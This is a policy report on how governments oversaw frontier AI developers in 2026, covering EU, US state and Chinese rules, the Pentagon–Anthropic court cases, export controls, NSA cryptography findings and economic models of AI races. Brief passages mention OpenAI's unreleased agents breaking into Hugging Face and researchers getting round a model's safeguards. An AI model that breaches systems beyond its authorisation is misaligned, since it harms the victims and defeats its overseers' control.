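| Staff | less than a third of the British total | over 100 technical staff, plus others | about 145, with 35 to 37 on the most powerful models |
| Access to models | by voluntary agreement | by voluntary agreement | by legal demand |
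| Power to stop a model | none of its own | none | yes, within the EU |

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, most of it on research and development. That total is several hundred times CAISI's yearly budget. The comparison slightly exaggerates the problem, because a government can test a frontier model without building one. The British institute, AISI, has done useful testing on a modest budget. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered, and none from CAISI.

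### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act gives regulators more legal power over frontier models than any other law in the West. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control and help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, Elon Musk's xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta has refused to sign.

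The Commission used its new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training material. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

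In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that Brussels could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission is also building secure facilities for its own tests so that it does not have to rely on what developers tell it (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026). It has been more willing to ask questions than to give orders, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, October 2026) describes criticism within Europe of its slow pace and limited resources.

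People outside the AI Office can help it by reporting violations, but some have better channels than others. A lab's employees can report wrongdoing anonymously, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider. But the complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

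The Act's rules on "high-risk" systems cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Technical standards were late, and European governments were worried about competitiveness. The delay does not affect frontier developers' duties, but it shows that dates set in law are not very firm commitments either.

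### California, New York and Illinois

The binding American rules written for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which also requires independent audits.

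These measures make it riskier for a company to lie about safety, but none of them lets an official block a model. California requires a lab to follow its published framework but lets the lab rewrite it if it publishes its reasons, so the law did not prevent Anthropic's revision of February 2026. The states' penalties are also small. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* puts their caps at between $1 million and $3 million. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million.

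### China's registration and content rules

Under interim rules that took effect in August 2023, companies in China must pass a security assessment and register their algorithm with the authorities before releasing a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for these assessments, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

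The Chinese authorities can therefore keep a chatbot from the public or take it offline, which no American state can do. They are clearly willing to accept the cost, since Beijing's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off the companies' value, as Chesterman recalls. But the tests mainly check a model's output. Political content heads the list of risks, and official guidance on loss of control is not binding. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a dangerous model inside a Chinese lab.

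| Regime | Can officials block a public release? | Can they stop a model used only inside a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, within the EU and in serious cases | Mostly not |
| California, New York, Illinois | No, though they can penalise broken disclosure duties | No, though California receives summaries of developers' own risk assessments |
| China | Yes, before or after launch | Not under the 2023 rules |
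| UK | Not under its voluntary testing system | No |

### Why Congress has passed no general AI law

Members of both parties have proposed federal rules, but they disagree about whether those rules should override state law, which is called preemption. Supporters of preemption argue that AI is an interstate business and that complying with fifty sets of rules would be wasteful. Opponents fear that Congress would abolish the states' protections and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws (MeriTalk, *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relied on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money.

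In June 2026 Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required licensed private bodies to audit large developers twice a year, and developers would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, but apparently not those on the use of AI. Most Democrats found the preemption too broad, which in Transformer's judgement all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. A narrower bill to establish CAISI in law won unanimous support in committee, but House budget rules held its funding to $20 million. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor a bill that Anthropic drafted has become law.

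The White House has changed direction on AI regulation. In March 2026 it told Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and less than three months later Trump signed an order that moved towards more oversight of the most powerful models.

The case for preemption is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because the three states' frontier measures are so similar that a company can largely comply with all of them together. A federal law that copied their duties and added audits would probably be an improvement. Preemption without such duties would remove the main binding safety rules on frontier developers in the United States.

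### Lobbying, hiring and borrowed expertise

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, testified to the Senate beside Sam Altman in 2023 and was worried afterward about regulatory capture. In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) thought Altman was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but expected poor rules if the large companies wrote them without independent scientists involved.

Some evidence supports him. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. The company had argued that general-purpose systems such as its own should not automatically count as high-risk, and the final Act did not treat them that way. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill, tougher than SB 53, that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI,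 Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Lobbying may not have decided either outcome, since European governments had their own reasons for wanting lighter rules and some independent academics also disliked the Californian bill.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues reached the agenda, and 13 described direct advocacy. The interviews are useful evidence about how companies seek influence, but they cannot measure how much influence companies gain.

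The AI industry also funds different sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, raised over $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

Hiring is a subtler problem, because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at CAISI, used to work at OpenAI. So did Jade Leung. She argued in 2018 that governments lacked the expertise to govern AI, and has since become chief technology officer of the British institute and AI adviser to the prime minister. Such people may sympathise with old colleagues or hope to return to industry, but they also know where a lab's tests are likely to be weak.

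A government that refuses to hire people who have worked at AI companies loses competence. In April 2026 the Trump administration removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, within days of his appointment, after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic. His successor lasted three months, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Yet the administration had taken its AI policy from David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, both technology investors.

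Governments can buy expertise, as Britain's AI Security Institute shows. It tells applicants that it pays a "technical talent allowance" on top of civil service salaries and can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has suggested bringing experts into government for short "tours of duty", which would spread knowledge but also create more potential conflicts of interest. Limiting officials' shareholdings and making them wait before rejoining the industry would reduce that risk.

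Governments that borrow resources from AI companies also become dependent on them. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies supporting Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, but ministers who accept such help may find it more awkward to regulate the donors.

### Who checks the government's experts

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of models in June 2026, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Supporters think this change could bring the testers more influence and money. That is plausible, because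 the centre's findings seem to have had little effect on the administration's decisions about particular models. But if testers answer to the president's staff and publish nothing, the White House can overrule them without anyone outside noticing.

In September, Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that Britain's institute had left a parliamentary committee's request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then proposed a date when members were away. As the committee's chair, he could demand an answer and publish his complaint.

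## Governments as customers and controllers: the American disputes of 2026

The US government needs the companies it might regulate. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy frontier models, the White House promotes the American AI industry, and officials in the same administration decide which models are too dangerous to release. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Clayton therefore leads the White House's work on AI while overseeing intelligence agencies that have their own uses for it.

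These roles conflict. A safety regulator wants a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably, while a general may regard a refusal as a fault. Officials who promote an industry also have a reason to play down its accidents. Nobody has separated the roles for AI, but Congress has separated promotion from safety before, in nuclear power. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and making it safe. Critics complained that the commission put promotion first, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to a separate agency.

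### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review. The military began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025, under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says in a court filing that it then agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It still would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

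In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply its technology. His other threat was to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude its products from government systems on security grounds. It is hard to see how both could be justified, since the first implies that Claude is essential to national security and the second implies that it is a danger.

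The deadline was 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February. At 3:47 pm, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk and said that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. He signed a formal determination on 3 March, Anthropic received notice by email the next day, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

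### The August ruling in California

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it.

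Judge Rita Lin in California heard the challenge to the section 3252 designation, along with the challenges to Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. She suspended the measures on 26 March and struck most of them down on 27 August. Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), opens by calling the government's record "slim". National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explains that the whole justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to support. In it, the government assumed that Anthropic kept a back door into its models after delivering them, a claim it later abandoned.

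Lin gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own: the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, excluded the company permanently without notice or a hearing, and exceeded its powers under section 3252. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Lin also noted that officials had kept discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model Mythos, which would have been unlikely if they feared sabotage (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes the passage). She rejected Anthropic's broader separation-of-powers claim and left the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere.

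TPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This is probably true, but it applies to every developer's models, so it has consequences for oversight generally. A customer that cannot inspect a product has to rely on the supplier, and a dispute over contract terms can then easily become a dispute over the supplier's loyalty.

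### The September ruling in Washington

The section 4713 case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges refused to suspend the order while they considered the case. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

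On 25 September the judges upheld the order by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude because it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and this training shapes how the product works. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but held that the company's motives did not matter under section 4713.

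The court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes evidence of two problems. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that its terms of use did not allow a possible military operation. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority also let Hegseth exclude Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system.

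The Pentagon had not given the notice and chance to reply that the law requires. The majority called this harmless because a reply would not have changed Hegseth's mind. That reasoning is uncomfortable, because an official who has already made up his mind most needs to hear the other side.

On free speech, the majority found that Anthropic lost its place as a Pentagon supplier because it refused a contract term. It noted that the Pentagon had worked with the company through years of public advocacy on AI safety. Lin had interpreted much the same events as punishment for criticism. Both explanations may be partly right, because the courts were judging different measures. A dispute over terms can explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from using it for unrelated work.

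Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so that the law covers only hostile or deceptive tampering. She warned that the majority would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review's commentary gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. Henderson's worry seems well founded for AI in particular, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests and could therefore fall under the majority's definition.

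Both rulings stand for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. The September ruling also does not bar other federal agencies from buying Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

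### OpenAI's contract

A few hours after Trump's announcement, Sam Altman said OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He claimed it contained the same two restrictions Anthropic had asked for. The wording OpenAI published is weaker. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and defines the limits by reference to existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978.

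Timothy Lee, the journalist who runs Understanding AI, points out that all these laws were in force when the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The public learned of that programme only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it. Lee also cites the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought smartphone location data without a warrant and believed it was entitled to do so. The contract does not make clear whether such purchases count as unconstrained monitoring.

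As further protections, OpenAI says it will train its models to refuse improper requests and place engineers with security clearances alongside the military. Lee doubts that refusals would be enough, because an agency could divide a surveillance programme among many copies of a model, none of which would have enough information to recognise it. The September ruling could also allow the Pentagon to designate OpenAI for training its models to refuse, if that training counts as manipulating them.

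### Who should set limits on military use

Hegseth held that the government, not a vendor, should decide which military uses are lawful. The democratic argument for this is good, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that courts must be able to review claims of national security. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system. A commander can't renegotiate a contract during a battle. That risk is a strong reason not to depend on Claude but a weaker reason for the designation, since the Pentagon had found another supplier within hours.

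Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, saw the dispute as an ordinary procurement disagreement. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026), published the day before the deadline, he argued that the military may choose what to buy and companies what to sell. Contractors in aerospace and cybersecurity routinely limit how customers operate their products.

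Anthropic's two restrictions have somewhat different bases. Lin's March order, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, records the company's view that Claude is not ready to be used safely for either autonomous weapons or surveillance. For weapons, this is partly an engineering claim, and Claude's developers are likely to know how it fails. But Anthropic has no special expertise in how far the state should watch its citizens. It may still decline to help with surveillance, as any citizen might, but its refusal protects people only until the government finds a more willing company.

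For that reason, both Castro and Lee want Congress to decide. A statute would apply whichever company's model an agency used, and officials could not remove it by threatening a supplier. History gives them some support, because Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015. But the programme had run for years because a secret court interpreted the law very generously, and Congress acted only after a leak. A new law would therefore also have to ensure that people outside the agencies could find out how officials were interpreting it. Congress has not passed one, so the main external limits are suppliers' refusals and lawsuits.

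### The export-control letter of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a compulsory directive.

The letter imposed an export control, a legal restriction on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, a more limited version that the company had released widely that week. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not screen out foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

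The company complained that the letter did not specify the government's concerns. It accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, citing press reports on Mondaq, says the likely reason for the letter was that an American company had told senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. Users might then have been able to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them.

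If so, the danger was serious, but the letter was a strange response to it. An American criminal could have used the same method as a foreign spy, and the letter did not restrict Americans. It removed the danger at home only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones.

The US government had long controlled exports of AI chips, but the letter extended its powers. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 indicate that remote access to software is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

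The letter cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep products from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought there was some factual basis for fearing that those services would misuse the models, but it found no precedent for using that regulation to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The government also approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the weaker model, remained restricted, and one of its customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The restriction began to loosen through private negotiation before any court had decided whether it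 was lawful. By October, AISI was testing again in Britain, so at least some foreigners had access to Anthropic's newer work.

### The Gold Eagle programme

The government soon took on a wider role in choosing trusted partners. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had been giving selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July CNBC reported that the administration was deciding who could join, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two anonymous sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

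There is a reasonable case for involving officials, because they may know things a lab does not, such as that a power company is under attack or that an applicant has ties to a hostile state. But early access is commercially valuable, and a government could use it to reward its friends. Unless officials publish their criteria, an excluded company cannot tell whether they thought it insecure, unimportant or politically unwelcome. A lab also cannot easily refuse to join a voluntary programme a month after the government showed it could shut a model down in an afternoon. In August, members of Congress criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

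### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The government's dealings with the labs over cryptography were even more private. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause the work, though VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a request to confine such research to small teams working closely with the agency. Neither account mentions a law that would have allowed the NSA to force the labs to comply.

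On 2 December the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Both planned to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

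The joint statement did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She may be right, but a pause could still delay adversaries who would otherwise steal the work. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it. A method for breaking encryption would be easier to steal than to discover. The labs also have an interest in continuing the research.

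The NSA has mixed interests too. It protects American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, so it benefits from knowing about weaknesses that nobody else has found. In 2014 the US standards agency withdrew a method of generating random numbers after Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. This time the NSA warned the public, and did so sooner than the companies had expected, which counts in its favour. Outsiders still cannot check whether it disclosed everything it should have.

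VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several models, and he likens this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models or explain the legal basis, so it is hard to judge how often this happens or whether the labs could have refused. If he is right, the government knows more about frontier AI than the small budget of its civilian testing centre suggests. The NSA has tens of thousands of staff and contractors, and VandeHei thinks it is the only federal agency able to test the top models properly. He considers its handling of the cryptographic findings a sign of good governance.

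### Authority without settled procedure

An agency that follows a settled procedure tells companies in advance what it can demand, gives reasons when it acts, and lets them reply and appeal. In 2026 the American government exercised considerable authority over frontier developers while giving them few of these protections.

| | Pentagon designation | Export-control letter | Cryptography request |
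|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Two procurement laws | A 2018 export law and a rule on foreign military intelligence | None reported |
| Process beforehand | An ultimatum, but no formal notice or hearing | None reported, and no specific reasons in the letter, according to Anthropic | Private consultation with the labs |
| Ways to contest it | Lawsuits in two courts | A lawsuit, which a customer filed | The labs could apparently refuse; outsiders did not know of it |
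| Result | One designation struck down, the other upheld | Partial exemption after two weeks | Restricted access, but no announced pause |

The advantage of this approach is speed. Commerce got two models taken offline on the day it sent its letter, whereas the European Commission had to wait two years to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. A government facing a dangerous release may have only hours, and a full hearing could take months. Secrecy can also be justified, because publishing detailed reasons for the cryptography request would have told attackers where to look.

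A law could let officials act quickly and secretly without improvising their powers. It could allow them to stop a model at once, but require them to give the developer written reasons and a court to review the order within days, in private if necessary. Proposals differ on who should hold that power. At present, a developer can't easily predict what will get it into trouble. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work because it kept restrictions on its model. Three months later it lost the use of two models, apparently because officials thought the models' restrictions were too easy to evade.

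That unpredictability could make the public less safe. A lab that has found a dangerous ability has less reason to report it promptly if officials might respond with a worldwide ban or use the report as leverage in a contract dispute. Castro also warned that companies might weaken their safeguards to remain eligible for government work. Anthropic reported its cryptography findings to a government it was suing, which is some evidence that labs will still report dangerous abilities. But Anthropic could withstand a dispute with Washington. It had the money to fight in two courts at once, and its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the Pentagon excluded it, as the D.C. Circuit noted. A smaller developer that depended on military contracts would probably have accepted Hegseth's terms, and the public might never have heard about those terms.

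## How competition between developers rewards speed over safety

Suppose two developers are building the same kind of AI, and whoever finishes first will win most of the customers. Each can spend the next month testing its model or improving it. Testing makes a disaster less likely for everybody, but only the developer that does it falls behind, so both may skip it. Anthropic cited this collective action problem when it changed its safety policy.

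In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts put competition between developers or states among the most severe. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations carried on as before. These estimates are opinions, and they don't explain when competition makes developers reckless. Economists and others have built models to work that out.

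### Two teams and one prize

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known early model of an AI race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms every team.

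A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is at its maximum. If A chose a safety level of 0.4, its score would be 0.4, and B could beat it with a safety level just below 0.1. B would do so, because even a small chance of a safe victory is worth more to it than A's success. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3, where B could at best tie by abandoning safety altogether. A then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

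If enmity is only 0.5, A can raise its safety level to 0.6 without giving B a reason to undercut it. B could still win by setting its own safety level just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing. B values a safe win by A at 0.5, so a 60% chance of one is already worth 0.3 to B. The chance of disaster falls to 40%. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity level, e, up to a maximum of 1.

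The equilibrium is different if teams know less. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne), again capped at 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1). The table gives the resulting average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
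|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals. Cutting corners on safety then offers only an uncertain improvement in a team's chances, whereas a team that knows it is close to a rival can see what it would gain.

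These results depend on the assumptions that there is only one prize and that taking less care always makes a team faster. If μ is large, so that ability matters much more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners, the teams choose to be careful. The teams also choose only once and cannot react to what their rivals do, which matters a great deal for the conclusion about information.

### When rivals can watch and respond

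*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each keep developing a technology until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when its rival stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the extra profit, competition pushes development only up to a definite point. At that point, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can also be an equilibrium.

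A firm has little reason to stop first if it thinks its rival may never stop, and when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring can make matters worse for a while because, at moderate levels of trust, quick detection means each firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop, so neither stops first.

In a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does.

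The result depends on how dangerous a race would be, summarised as a single rate. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing regardless of the other firm is not. Between the two values, both are possible. The thresholds differ because two firms that speed up together each lose β to the other's progress, while a firm deciding alone takes its rival's speed as given and considers only the α it would gain.

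In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is 0.9, two tied firms would each expect 0.40 from pacing together and about 0.345 from racing, measured against their current rate of profit. But a firm slightly ahead expects only 0.340 if it slows down for a while and its rival never does. It therefore races, although both firms would be better off if neither did.

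Secrecy makes this worse because a firm that can keep a new model internal for some time can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if that delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model poses no danger until the firm deploys it, which looks optimistic after OpenAI's unreleased agents broke into Hugging Face.

Information about rivals increases the danger in the 2016 model and usually reduces it in the 2026 ones. The later models' assumption seems more realistic for AI, because labs revise their plans every few weeks and can respond when a rival slows down. But they need to see whether the rival has slowed down. Knowing only that a rival is close behind could still encourage them to cut corners.

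In both 2026 papers, firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. An accident that killed many people but left the industry in business would matter much less to them. Firms could then be in the range where they always race, even if the danger to the public was high.

### More competitors, and a race not worth winning

More competition between AI companies could make advanced AI more dangerous, even though competition usually helps customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, as the number of firms rises, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to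 be disastrous.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and finds that the risk of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race, but only under the extreme assumption that whoever comes second loses everything.

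These arguments work best for a firm that thinks its own entry hardly changes the overall risk. That belief is plausible for the tenth lab but much less so for the leading lab, whose progress determines how dangerous the most advanced model is.

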